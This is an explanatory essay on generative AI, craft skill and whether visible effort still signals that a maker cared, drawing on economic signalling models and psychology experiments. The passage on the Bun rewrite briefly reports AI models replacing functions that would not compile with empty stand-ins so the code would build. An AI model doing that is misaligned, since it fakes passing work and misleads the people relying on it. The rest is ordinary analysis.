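# AI-made creative work, the loss of craft skill, and whether effort still shows that a maker cared

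## What is the worry about effort, craft and care?

People often form a view of the maker of a picture, essay or game as well as of the work, based partly on effort, meaning the time, attention and labour the maker spent. Someone who spends months drawing a long animation by hand probably cares about it, meaning they want it to be good and to serve its audience. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code from a written request, weakens this inference because anyone can now get a polished result in minutes. It also revives an old question about whether makers lose the ability to do a job once a machine does it for them.

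### Royalty's argument

Nolen Royalty builds odd, playful projects for the internet and likes finding other people's. In *Legibility of Effort* (2026), he writes that large language models have made a lot of work easier and so have broken the rules of thumb people used to estimate how much work something took. As a result, makers who did work hard have more trouble showing it. Royalty uses "legibility of effort" to mean how easily an outsider can see that a person put real work into something. He minds losing it because "someone spent time on this" used to stand in for "this is worth engaging with". He also admits that he likes it when people notice his effort.

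Writing is his first case. Plenty of writing on the internet was bad long before AI, but readers could still reasonably assume that "someone cared enough to write this." That meant only that a person had wanted to say something enough to type it. Readers can no longer conclude even that from a page of plausible text.

Websites are the second case. Royalty and some friends keep a running list of signs that a site was "vibe-coded", meaning that its maker described what they wanted to an AI model and accepted its code with little or no reading. The signs include a warm cream background and a headline with one word in a different font and colour. Neither is bad design, but when Royalty sees them he assumes that the maker gave no thought to how the site looks, and often that they gave little thought to the rest of it. He concedes that this is unfair. The test is also easy to evade, since a maker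 who knows the list can ask the model to avoid everything on it.

Programmers have noticed the same thing about code. Simon Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, recalls that a project with a hundred recorded changes, a good introductory page and automated tests used to be fair proof of "care and attention". He can now produce all of that with AI in half an hour, and he cannot tell the result from a project that somebody worked hard on, even when the project is his own. Royalty adds that the volunteers who maintain open-source software struggle with the same problem when they sort contributions from strangers.

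Royalty thinks a good thing still requires its maker to make a great many decisions, and that making them is still very hard. His example is GardenCam, a website that let people watch the street celebrations outside Madison Square Garden through New York's traffic cameras after the Knicks won the basketball championship. Plenty of people could have vibe-coded it, but the person who did make it, Morry Kolman, had already built a popular way to take selfies with the same cameras. Royalty observes that people who were good at some odd, specific thing a few years ago are still good at it.

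The example closest to his own experience is a version he made in 2023 of Flappy Bird, the phone game in which the player taps to keep a bird in the air. His version runs inside Finder, the Mac's file browser. He explained in eieio.games' *Flappy Dird* (2023) that the picture is made of emoji in file names. A script draws each frame by renaming files in a folder the player can't see, then switches the window to that folder. Selecting any file makes the bird jump. The picture in an early version tore visibly as it redrew, and a later version ran at only one frame per second. After several rounds of rework, the game reached four frames per second but still missed some of the player's clicks.

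In Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2023), the blogger John Gruber called the game "utterly useless but completely joyful", and he liked the detailed explanation even better than the game. Royalty thinks the joy came from the uselessness together with the labour. That seems right, and the uselessness is also part of the evidence that the maker cared. Someone may spend hours on a useful program for money or out of need, but it is hard to explain why anyone would spend them on a bird made of file names unless they loved doing it.

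He now feels less sure that he could convey such labour to strangers, and for some projects he isn't sure he would have to make any effort at all, so he blogs less about making computers do funny things. Hard work that nobody can see is a different trouble from work that is no longer needed. His point about decisions suggests that the first is more common for anyone trying to make something good, and he remarks that he has seen no flood of other people running games inside Finder. He has been drawn to hardware, where making a physical object still takes visible work, and he has seen people joke about leaving typos in emails to prove that they wrote them. He offers no solution. The essay is one maker's testimony, with some agreement from his friends, and it doesn't measure how common the worry is.

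### Effort, skill, care and quality

Much of the argument over AI-made work doesn't distinguish between effort, skill, care and quality. These used to occur together often enough that few people needed to separate them. Effort and care have the meanings given above. Skill is the ability, built up by practice, to get a result on purpose. Quality is how well the work does its job, or how good it is to read, hear or look at, whoever or whatever made it.

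Effort, skill, care and quality can each occur without the others. Factory work is the standard example of effort alone. William Morris, in *The Revival of Handicraft* (1888), described how the craftsman had turned into "a tender of machines". Such a worker might put in a long, tiring day with little skill, no say in the design and no reason to care about it, and Morris judged the goods ugly. An experienced copywriter who writes a fluent, misleading product description in five minutes shows skill alone. Someone who badly wants to comfort a bereaved friend but has no gift for words, and sends two clumsy lines from a train, shows care alone. Quality alone is now common in programming. Willison says that if he asks Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, for a simple service that runs a database query and returns the results, it will just do it right. Someone untrained,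 hurried and indifferent to the outcome could ask for the same service and get it.

People tend to use the word "craft" for all of these things together, which hides the differences between them. *Craftsmanship*, from the woodworking magazine Mortise & Tenon, quotes in full a more careful definition by David Pye, who wrote about workmanship. Pye defined craftsmanship as work with any technique or apparatus in which the quality of the result is not fixed beforehand but depends on the judgement, dexterity and care that the maker exercises while working. He called it the workmanship of risk, because the maker can spoil the piece at any moment. Its opposite is the workmanship of certainty, in which the result is fixed once production begins. Mortise & Tenon treats the two as ends of a scale and puts a hand plane nearer to risk than a computer-controlled cutting machine.

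Pye's definition doesn't exclude machines, so it doesn't exclude AI. A person who types one request and keeps the first picture is hardly practising craft in his sense, because nothing depends on their judgement after the request. Someone who rejects forty pictures and repaints half of the next is much closer. In this report, craft means skilled making in which the result depends on the maker's judgement and practice throughout.

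### A lost sign and a lost skill

The worry contains two separate claims. The first is that audiences have lost a sign that used to help them tell caring makers from indifferent ones. The second is that makers who hand over the work lose the skill of doing it, and perhaps their attachment to what they make. This loss of skill is usually called deskilling, which covers both losing an ability and no longer needing it when a machine or a reorganised process takes over part of the work.

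Either claim could be true while the other is false. Kolman's ability is intact, according to Royalty, but a stranger looking at GardenCam can't quickly tell that it wasn't made in an afternoon of prompting. An illustrator who honestly labels every AI picture misleads nobody about how she made it, but she may still get out of practice at drawing. The claims also need different evidence. Researchers have to find out what people infer from a work, and whether they are right, to test the audience's side, and they have to follow the makers to test the other. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) draws much the same line by separating studies of how audiences react to AI-assisted work from its own experiments on how creators feel about it, though feeling detached from a piece of work is also different from being unable to do it.

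Some programmers' experience even points away from deskilling. Royalty quotes one, Sunil Pai, who wondered whether he was exhausted because AI agents now do all the easy parts and leave him only the hard ones. A job like that demands more skill per hour than before, but it is unclear whether people can build that skill without ever having done the easy parts.

### A year's work in eleven days

One documented software project shows how much AI can reduce the human time needed to make something. Bun is a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, spent a year writing the first version by hand in a programming language called Zig. By 2026 it had grown to 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and he wanted to rewrite it in Rust, a language that prevents several common kinds of memory error. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that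 three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. One engineer using AI models to write the code finished and merged the new version in eleven days, from 3 to 14 May 2026. By Sumner's estimate, this reduced the human time roughly a hundredfold.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude, Anthropic's model, how patterns in the old language should map onto the new one, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the new version, two more looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once and wrote some 1,300 lines a minute. When they produced bad code, for example by replacing functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, he changed the instructions rather than fixing the code himself. On his link blog, Willison (2026) called the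 port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". The work still took skill even though much of the labour was gone, which fits Royalty's remark about decisions.

The case is limited evidence of what AI does to making in general. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the year of work he compares against is his own guess. The models had an existing program to translate and a test suite with more than a million checks to satisfy, so people had already decided nearly everything Bun should do. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices, well beyond a hobbyist's budget.

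Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, makes a more basic objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He says that bugs go away when people put in the time to find them, and he asks why anyone should trust tests that missed so many bugs in the old code to catch the bugs in a million new lines that nobody had reviewed. Sumner reports that he read a lot of the new code beside the old, that the new version fixes 128 bugs, and that the port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. The tests missed those 19, so Kelley has a point, though 19 is a small number for a change of that size.

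The most important point for the worry about effort is that an outsider could see little of this. Sumner describes the new code as so similar to the old that anyone who understood one would understand the other. Anthropic moved Claude Code onto the Rust version in June and, he writes, "barely anyone noticed". The record of changes reveals the method, since it shows 695 changes in the busiest hour. But someone who read only the program would have trouble telling which version took years of human work and which took eleven days.

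### The older objection to machines

The art critic John Ruskin made a related complaint about industry in 1853 in *The Nature of Gothic*, a chapter of *The Stones of Venice*, much of which Church Life Journal's *The Nature of Gothic and Modern Oblivion* reprints. Ruskin thought that the machine age had taken away the workman's freedom to think. He told readers that the perfect mouldings in their own rooms were signs of a kind of slavery, because a man can work as accurately as a tool only by giving up everything else in him. He saw the ugly goblins on an old cathedral as signs of liberty, since each carver had been free to try something and get it wrong. He wrote that factories divided men rather than labour, until a worker had too little intelligence left to make a whole pin. Elsewhere in the chapter he objected to having one man always thinking and another always working. Ruskin read objects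 for evidence about their makers and trusted roughness over polish, much as Royalty finds a deliberately bad-looking website more interesting than a bland, beautiful one. Pye later attacked this reasoning, and Mortise & Tenon's *Podcast 61*, a discussion of his critique, opens with the reminder that handmade does not mean shoddy.

Morris, a designer and socialist, thought that machine production had taken the pleasure out of work and the beauty out of ordinary goods. In *Art and Labour*, he had defined art as any beauty that people produce by labour of mind or body, so he saw the two losses as closely connected. His history of production, taken largely from Marx, has three stages: the medieval craftsman helped by tools, the workshop hand who was one part of a human machine, and the machine-tender. To illustrate the loss of skill, he said that a customer who wanted an extra inch on a hat brim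 would have to persuade a manufacturer to turn one of his hands into a craftsman for the occasion, "and a very poor handicraftsman he will be". Morris also noticed that buyers no longer knew how their goods were made or what difficulties the work involved, and so had lost their sympathy with the life of the workshop. Royalty made a similar complaint 138 years later. Morris did not want to abolish machinery. He called it an evil as a condition of life but indispensable as a means of forcing better conditions, and he hoped that a society of equals would become its master.

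In *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* (1936), the German critic Walter Benjamin asked what happens to a painting or a statue once photography and film can copy it without limit. He argued that the copy lacks the original's "aura", its unique existence in one place, with the history of ownership and wear that makes it authentic. He also saw a gain, because copying freed art from its old dependence on ritual. The maker's effort has little bearing on aura in this sense. Shooting a film takes enormous labour, yet Benjamin thought a film had no aura, and a painting that took an hour loses its aura in the same way as one that took ten years when somebody photographs it. Carson and colleagues place Benjamin next to Ruskin as a forerunner of today's unease about AI, and his work does help to explain why people want to know where a thing came from.

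## When does effort reveal care, and what happens when effort becomes cheap?

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a paper about hiring, gave economists a standard account of how strangers can learn about a person from what that person does. An employer can't know in advance how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be excellent. But the employer can see the applicant's education, which takes money, time and what Spence calls psychic cost, roughly how unpleasant the studying is. Spence asked when an employer could learn anything about an applicant's productivity from their education.

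His answer is that education has to cost productive people less than it costs unproductive ones. Otherwise everyone faces the same wages and costs and makes the same choice, so employers can't tell them apart. In his example, weak workers are worth 1 to the employer and pay 1 for each unit of education, while strong workers are worth 2 and pay half as much per unit. Suppose employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. A weak worker who gets that much education gains 1 in wages, so he won't get it if it costs him more than 1. A strong worker pays half as much, so she will get it as long as the requirement is below 2 units. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups, and employers' experience with the people they hire confirms their belief that the educated ones are more productive. This happens even though studying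 doesn't make anyone more productive in the example, and it doesn't require anyone to think of studying as a message.

The same reasoning applies to care. Economists call an act of this kind a costly signal. It shows a hidden trait because people without the trait find the act not worth doing.

### When twenty hours become one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that being seen as a caring maker is worth 10 to anyone, in money or reputation. Each hour of work subtracts 0.2 from that for a caring maker, who enjoys most of the work, and 0.6 for an indifferent one. A 20-hour animation subtracts 4 for the caring maker and 12 for the indifferent one, which would leave the first 6 ahead and the second 2 behind. Only the caring maker makes it, so an audience that sees such an animation can safely conclude that its maker cared. This is a separating outcome, in which different types of maker act differently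 and other people can tell them apart.

If AI cuts the job to one hour, the burden is 0.2 for her and 0.6 for him, so both of them do it. This is a pooling outcome, in which both types act alike. Because the audience can't tell them apart, its belief that the maker cares falls to the base rate, the share of all makers who care. If that share is 20% and the reward shrinks with the belief, each maker gets 2 for the animation. That still outweighs the burden for both, so they keep making it as long as audiences assume that people who don't are indifferent.

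The indifferent maker gives up when 0.6 times the hours exceeds 10, just before 17 hours. The caring maker gives up at 50 hours. Only the caring maker would therefore finish a task that still takes between 17 and 50 hours when both use AI for everything it can do.

| Hours the work takes | Cost to the caring maker | Cost to the indifferent maker | Who makes it for a reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
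| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Both |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | Both |
| 20 | 4 | 12 | Only the caring maker |
| 60 | 12 | 36 | Neither |

If AI made all work twenty times faster, a maker who wanted to stand out would need a project that used to take roughly 340 to 1,000 hours. Such a project may not exist in her medium. Spence points out that a signal must be harder for some people to send than for others, but that this isn't enough, because a signal of the right size also has to be available. If makers could choose only between one-hour works and 60-hour works, everyone would choose the one-hour works.

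Spence also notes that raising the requirement within the range uses up resources without sorting people more accurately. A 17-hour task leaves the caring maker with 6.6, while a 49-hour task leaves her with 0.2 for the same recognition. If most makers cared, she might even be better off without any signal. For example, if 70% of makers cared, audiences that couldn't tell them apart would give everyone credit worth 7, more than the 6 she has left after proving herself for 20 hours.

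### Why high cost is not enough

The audience learns about care only when the sacrifice, compared with the reward, differs between the two makers, so a big sacrifice does not prove sincerity by itself. If the 20-hour animation required a sacrifice of 4 from each maker, both would make it, and if it required 12 from each, neither would.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested this with 196 students in Budapest. In each round a computer secretly made some players high types and others low types. Each of them sent one of two symbols to a receiver, who then decided whether to hand over a resource. Every sender wanted the resource, which was worth 1,200 forints to them, but receivers did well only if they gave it to high types and refused low types. When the two symbols cost the same, senders chose the one that matched their type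 49% of the time, no better than chance. The figure was 56% when the stronger symbol cost every sender an extra 1,500 forints, more than the resource was worth, and 71% when it cost low types an extra 1,500 and high types only an extra 200.

The researchers also varied whether high types paid 100 forints for the stronger symbol, used it free or received 100 for it. Honesty stayed between 57% and 60%, with no significant difference, so the cost gap between the types mattered much more than how much sincere senders paid. Even under the best cost structure, receivers judged correctly only 58% of the time, which suggests that real people sort each other less accurately than the theory predicts.

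Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the general point mathematically. An honest signal can burden the sincere sender, make no difference to her, or even benefit her. If each hour of animating gave the caring maker pleasure worth 0.1, her 20 hours would still be convincing, because the work of copying them would still be a burden of 12 to the indifferent maker. Even if Royalty enjoyed building Flappy Bird in Finder, it is no weaker as evidence of care.

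Enjoying the work is still different from caring about it, since someone can love drawing and give no thought to who will see the result. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) describes a second way for effort to distinguish people, which fits care better. In this version, the act is equally burdensome for everyone, but some people get more out of it. Suppose both makers find an hour equally tedious, at 0.6, but the caring one gets an extra 8 from knowing that the animation is good. Making it takes 20 hours, a burden of 12. She gains 18, so she makes it, while he gains 10 and doesn't. AI removes this distinction too, because it cuts the work to one hour, a burden small enough that both of them will go ahead.

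Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that a signal collapses if AI makes it equally easy for everyone, but keeps some power if AI only halves everyone's burden. They are right, but the signal can still fail when the reward is large. Halving the first example's 20 hours leaves burdens of 2 and 6, and both makers would do the work for a reward of 10. The remaining gap can still distinguish the makers when the reward is smaller. If being seen as caring were worth 0.5, only one of them would do a one-hour work with burdens of 0.2 and 0.6. For this reason, a quick, thoughtful message to a friend may still show care, even though an equally quick portfolio piece doesn't.

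### When polish is only a clue

In the example so far, a caring maker always produces the animation and, before AI, an indifferent one never does. In reality, some caring makers produce rough work and some indifferent ones produce polished work, so audiences can only become more or less confident that the maker cared. Bayes' rule gives the size of that change.

Suppose that, before AI, 200 of every 1,000 makers care about their work, and that 80% of the caring makers' work is polished, compared with 10% of the indifferent makers' work. If each maker produces one work, that gives 160 polished works by makers who care and 80 by makers who don't. Someone who sees a polished work can therefore put the chance that its maker cared at 160 in 240, or 67%, up from 20% before they saw it.

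Suppose that after AI arrives, 90% of caring makers' works and 70% of indifferent makers' works are polished. That gives 180 polished works by caring makers and 560 by indifferent ones, so the chance that a polished work came from a caring maker is 180 in 740, or 24%, barely above the base rate. Caring makers are no fewer or worse than before, and slightly more of their work is polished. The chance fell almost entirely because indifferent makers now produce much more polished work. Polish is weaker evidence of care because the ratio between the two rates has dropped from 8 to about 1.3.

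Even when polish is a weak sign of care, roughness can still suggest indifference. In the second case, only 10% of caring makers' work is rough, against 30% of indifferent makers' work, so a rough piece has about an 8% chance of coming from someone who cares. The typos that people joke about leaving in their emails would be a sign of care only if they were more common among careful writers than careless ones. Even then, the sign would be easy to fake, because anyone could ask an AI model to add typos.

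Audiences may not adjust their beliefs this way. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 people to imagine receiving an email and to judge its sender. Participants who heard nothing about AI formed almost the same impression as those who knew that the sender had written every word, although 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. These readers seem to have valued polished writing as much as they would have before AI could produce it.

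The employers in Spence's model would eventually correct such a mistake because they find out how productive their new workers are. Readers almost never find out whether an essay's writer cared, so mistaken beliefs about care could last much longer than mistaken beliefs about ability, and indifferent makers would get credit for caring in the meantime.

### Ability, money and ambition

The worked example assumes that the two makers differ only in how much they care. If they differ in other ways, it becomes hard to tell whether the 20-hour animation shows care. A skilled but indifferent animator might finish it in 8 hours, at a cost of 4.8, and still gain from the reward. A rich one could pay somebody else 5 to do it. A very ambitious one, to whom a good reputation is worth 15, would still gain after working all 20 hours. A caring beginner who needed 60 hours would have to give up.

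Spence notes in a footnote that the effort or expense of sending a signal can track one kind of productive capability and not another. Most economic research on AI and signalling is about ability. For example, Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, assume that more able freelancers find it easier to put effort into a job application, and they find that tailored applications were a much weaker signal once AI could write them. Before then, employers may have learned from these applications mainly who was good at the job, rather than who cared about it.

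In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) distinguish a person's "natural action", which is what she would do if nobody were judging her, from her "gaming ability", which is how easily she can do more than that. They show that as the rewards for being judged well grow or manipulation gets easier, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. What most people mean by care is close to natural action, such as the hours someone would put into a game that nobody would ever review. Skill with AI tools is closer to gaming ability, and polished work may increasingly be evidence of that skill.

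Apologies show why ability and care need separate evidence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that a good apology has to show that the offender understands what went wrong and values the relationship enough to have thought hard about it. A heartfelt apology for the wrong offence fails however long it took to write, and so does an accurate one that seems effortless. AI can write an accurate account of the harm for an offender who never worked it out, so the injured person loses evidence of both understanding and care.

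### Where the saved hours go

Two recent models of ability suggest that when work becomes easier to produce, some people may work harder because everyone else's output has improved.

In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Workers of middling ability do some of the work themselves and buy the rest. The most able buy nothing, and unless AI is very cheap, they work harder than they did before it existed, because less able workers have raised the standard by buying AI output. But when the output is useful only for impressing others, as with coursework, effort falls to nothing as the price of AI approaches zero, and no one has enough reason to try to stand out.

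Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, starts from the fact that AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones. In some cases, a weak applicant with AI can improve a cover letter with less effort than a strong applicant writing by hand. The strong applicant then has to write a much better letter to stand out. If that takes more effort than the recognition is worth, everyone may send the same letter. In other cases, only some weak applicants send the same letter as the strong ones, and the rest reveal themselves by submitting the bare minimum. Employers can also ask for evidence that AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial. But Vaccari finds that society can be worse off even when employers identify every strong applicant, because standing out can take more extra effort than AI saves.

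The same reversal could happen to the two animators. If she works by hand for 20 hours and he uses AI for one, her burden is 4 and his is 0.6. The caring maker now has the greater burden, and an audience that sees only the finished animation has no reason to favour her.

These models of ability leave out care as a motive. A maker who wants the animation to be good might spend the other 19 hours improving the one-hour version. Those hours are a burden of 3.8 for her but would be 11.4 for the indifferent maker, so he stops at the one-hour version. Effort then distinguishes the two makers again, provided that people can see what the extra hours added. Royalty's point that good work still takes a great many decisions suggests that they sometimes can. If nobody notices the extra care, her animation is better but she gets no more credit than he does.

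### The cost of looking closely

Noticing care takes effort too. Suppose a careful look at a polished work takes a reader 1 unit of effort, and finding that its maker cared brings a benefit equal to 3 units. With the figures from before AI, a careful look has a 67% chance of finding this, so its average benefit is 2 units. With the later figures, the average benefit is about 0.7 units, less than the effort of looking. A sensible reader then stops looking carefully, and makers who care lose the people who would have recognised their work.

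In *An Attention Economy Model of Co-evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) model what happens when makers and audiences both respond in this way. Makers choose between high effort, which has a cost, and low effort, which has none. Each releases one item per round and earns the same amount per view. Viewers have time for only a fraction of the items. They can either accept a search cost to watch good items first or avoid it by watching at random. Over time, makers and viewers copy whichever strategy has been giving better returns.

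High effort dies out completely, wherever the process starts, when

m × s × (1 − s) × g < c

Here m is the number of items, s is the share of them that a viewer has time for, g is how much more a viewer gets from a good item than from a bad one, and c is the cost of searching. s × (1 − s) is largest when s is one half, because a viewer gains little from choosing well if they can watch almost nothing, or if they watch nearly everything and will see the good items anyway. With 20 items, time for half of them and a quality gap of 1, the left side is 5, so careful work disappears if c is 10.

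Higher pay per view can't rescue careful work if viewers have no reason to search, because that condition doesn't depend on what makers earn. When viewers do have a reason, the outcome depends on pay. If pay is low relative to the effort careful work takes, all the viewers search but only some of the makers do careful work. If it is high enough, careful makers and selective viewers persist alongside careless and passive ones. In Chujyo and colleagues' numerical example of this last case, about 93% of makers put in high effort though only about 4% of viewers search, so a small minority of selective viewers can be enough to sustain careful work. Even then, a market where nobody searches and nobody does careful work remains stable, because there is almost nothing good to find and no searching viewers to reward good work.

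They tentatively suggest that generative AI pushes markets towards collapse by giving viewers so much material that searching becomes harder. AI could also shrink the quality gap, which would give viewers less reason to search but also mean they lose less when they don't. If AI makes good work easier to produce, it helps careful makers wherever viewers are still selective.

The model is deliberately simple. High effort always produces high quality, and a viewer who pays to search always recognises it. All makers face the same costs, all viewers have the same tastes, and the size of the market is fixed. Most importantly for the question of care, makers act only for reward, so none would keep making an effort once the reward had gone. In real markets some makers would, and their work would survive the collapse, but viewers would find it only by chance.

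## How do people use effort to judge a work?

Examining a work carefully takes time, so people often judge it partly by what they hear about how it was made. A carpet seller who mentions eight months of knotting is counting on this. Studies in psychology and marketing suggest three reasons why effort affects people's judgments. People may take effort as a sign of quality, assuming that something that took longer is probably better. They may take it as a sign that the maker cared about the work, since few people work that hard on something they don't love. Or they may admire effort, or want to repay it, regardless of the result.

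Almost all of these experiments study perceived effort, the effort an audience believes went into a work, whether or not the belief is true. Researchers typically kept the work the same and changed only what they told people about how it was made. This is a good way to test whether people respond to effort, but it can't show whether they could detect effort without being told about it, or whether effort would be a good guide for judging the work if they did.

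### Hours as a clue to quality

Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt's *The effort heuristic* (2004) named the habit of judging a work to be better because it seems to have taken more effort. In the first of its three experiments, people rated how good a poem was and how much they enjoyed it, and guessed what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Some heard that the poet had spent 4 hours on it, and others heard 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem more favourably and guessed a higher price.

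The next experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. Everyone rated each painting separately and then compared the two. People who thought *12 Lines* had taken longer preferred it and put a higher price on it, while those who thought *Big Abstract* had taken longer tended to favour that one. Because the two groups heard opposite hours, a difference in the paintings' quality or appeal can't by itself explain why preferences changed with the hours.

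Some participants described themselves as art experts, and they seemed to rely on the reported hours of work as much as the novices did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that effort matters just to people who don't know the field. Calling oneself an expert is a poor test of expertise, and even a real expert may find it hard to say which of two abstract paintings is better.

In the last experiment, people rated pictures of medieval arms and armour. The researchers told them that a blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on the last piece, and showed it in either a sharp or a low-resolution picture. People rated the armour higher when they believed it had taken 110 hours, and the stated hours affected ratings more when the picture was low-resolution.

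People who can see the rivets and the finish can judge the workmanship directly, but a blurred picture leaves them little to judge by except the hours spent. If people admired long labour purely for its own sake, they should have admired it about equally in both pictures. The result therefore fits the idea that people use effort as a clue to quality, and that they need this clue most when they can't see the quality for themselves. Most software users are always in that position because they can't read the code.

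### How far to trust the effect

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the poem and painting experiments. They recruited their first sample on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, a similar website aimed at researchers, with mixed results.

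One possible explanation is that the two experiments asked for different kinds of judgement. People who hear that one painting took 4 hours and another took 26 can compare the two times. If they hear only that a poem took 18 hours, they need to know how long poems usually take, and most people don't. Another possibility is that seeing two paintings with different times makes it easy to guess what the researchers are looking for, and some participants may give the answer they think is expected.

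The painting result deserves moderate confidence because a separate team replicated it nearly twenty years later, but the poem result deserves much less. The effect of blurring is plausible, but it has less support than the painting result because Ziano's team did not repeat the armour experiment. It is reasonable to believe that hearing a work took many hours sometimes raises people's opinion of it, especially when they compare it with one that took less time, but the evidence doesn't justify treating this as a general rule.

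Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what people believe about the activity. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, gave participants one of two common ideas, either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. In a subtler version, they changed whether participants first judged the work's quality or the artist's talent. Participants took high effort as a sign of high quality only when they had in mind the idea that good art takes effort. Someone who thinks art is mostly talent may take 26 hours as a sign that the painter was struggling.

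Hearing that a work took a lot of effort can even lower people's ratings of it. *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations* describes three experiments in which undergraduates rated twenty drawings from a standard test as less creative when told that the drawings had taken a lot of effort. "Little-c" is psychologists' term for everyday creativity, as opposed to the professional kind. The suggested explanation is that people praise professionals for working hard but expect amateurs' creativity to come easily.

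Extra effort doesn't always show in the result. In one experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, people who had put more effort into writing an advertising slogan rated their own slogans higher than people who had put in less (4.84 against 3.95). But 24 independent judges gave the two sets almost identical marks, 2.54 and 2.48 on a seven-point scale. The experiment included only 35 slogans, but it illustrates why a maker who wants credit for hard work usually has to tell people about it.

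### Love in a handmade object

People can also treat effort as evidence of what the maker felt, which is much closer to care. The main evidence comes from the handmade effect, the finding that people prefer products described as handmade. Martin Schreier, one of the researchers who named it, told handWERK in an interview that he and his colleagues began by noticing that companies were promoting handmade goods again. They supposed that the word helped sales, since companies were using it, and wanted to know what it made customers think of.

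*The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) reports four studies that compared people's reactions to products described as handmade and as machine-made. People found products more attractive when they were described as handmade, largely because they felt that such products symbolically "contain love". Perceived love still helped to explain the preference after the researchers accounted for beliefs that handmade products take more effort, are better made, are more unusual or authentic, or give their makers more pride.

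This kind of analysis is called mediation. The researchers check whether products described as handmade get higher ratings of love, whether people like a product more when they rate it higher on love, and how far the love ratings can explain the link between the description and the liking. The analysis suggests that seeing love caused the liking but doesn't prove it, because people who already like a mug may be more willing to say that somebody made it with love.

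The evidence about gifts is more persuasive because it compares purchases in which love matters more or less to the buyer. Fuchs and colleagues found that people were keener to buy handmade than machine-made products for someone they loved, but not for a more distant recipient. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the product that performed best. If buyers valued handmade products only because they seemed well made, they should have preferred them for any recipient and paid the most for them when they wanted the best performance.

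It makes sense that love and effort don't always go together in these studies, since a buyer can't tell from the word "handmade" how long something took to make. A potter may throw a mug in a few minutes, while an engineer may spend months designing the machine that stamps out a million of them. The engineer has put in far more work, and perhaps just as much love, but the buyer can't easily connect any of it with a single mug.

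*Consumers value handmade products* (2015), a press release from the American Marketing Association, reports that the effect appeared even when customers had no idea who the maker was. A man who buys his wife a handmade scarf is using a stranger's love for the work to express his own love for her, though he may have spent only ten minutes in a shop. The press release also advises managers that few products today are purely handmade or machine-made, which leaves them a lot of freedom in describing a product. In terms of Spence's hiring model, the description is a poor signal because an indifferent seller can use it about as easily as a caring one.

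*Made with Love*, an account of research at the Queensland University of Technology, advises sellers that emotional language about how a product was made works on shoppers who consider their gifts carefully, while people in a hurry would rather not read about it. Carson and colleagues found that love also matters on the maker's side. It helped to explain why people's AI-assisted work felt less authentic to them, even after accounting for differences in effort.

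### Originals, copies and the artist's hand

Forgeries are a useful test because the object stays the same while beliefs about its history change. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes *The Disciples at Emmaus*, which sold as a Vermeer in 1937 and lost its value when it turned out to be the work of the forger Han van Meegeren. The paint and the labour that went into it were the same as before, so buyers had been paying for something other than the hours of work.

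George Newman and Paul Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012) examines two things art buyers might be paying for. One is the performance, the creative act that produced the work. The other is contagion, the feeling that an object picks up something of the person who touched it, as when a fan treasures a rock star's old jacket.

In an experiment on performance, 180 people valued two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half heard that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and they valued the pictures about equally. The rest heard that one artist had copied the other's painting, and they valued the copy especially low and the original especially high. Everyone knew that only one of each picture existed, so rarity can't explain the difference. Effort doesn't explain it easily either, because a faithful copy can take as long as the original. A copyist does skip the work of deciding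 what to paint and how, which Royalty thinks is still hard. But participants may also have assumed that copying was quicker, which the experiment doesn't rule out.

Another experiment tested contagion. Jarrett reports that 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making a piece of furniture, in a process that was either very hands-on or left largely to machinery. People valued the sculpture much more when the sculptor had worked on it by hand, especially when he had made only one. Working by hand mattered far less for the furniture. Handwork usually takes longer, so perceived effort may explain some of this. But if effort were all that mattered, the furniture should have gained from it too.

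Carson and colleagues cite research showing that, in numbered editions, people pay more for works with lower serial numbers, which seem closer to the moment of creation. The third print takes no more work than the ninetieth, so the higher price doesn't reflect extra work.

*The Mind in the Object* proposes a rival explanation, that people value human expression in a material form. Its studies compared symbolic, functional and purely decorative objects made by people or machines, with symbolic content that came from either a person or software. The proposed source of value applied only to the symbolic objects, and touch, scarcity and creative performance could not account for it. This would explain why people care more about a sculpture being made by hand than a cabinet. It also suggests that people should mind a machine's involvement much more in a love poem than in a spreadsheet, however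 much work each would have taken by hand.

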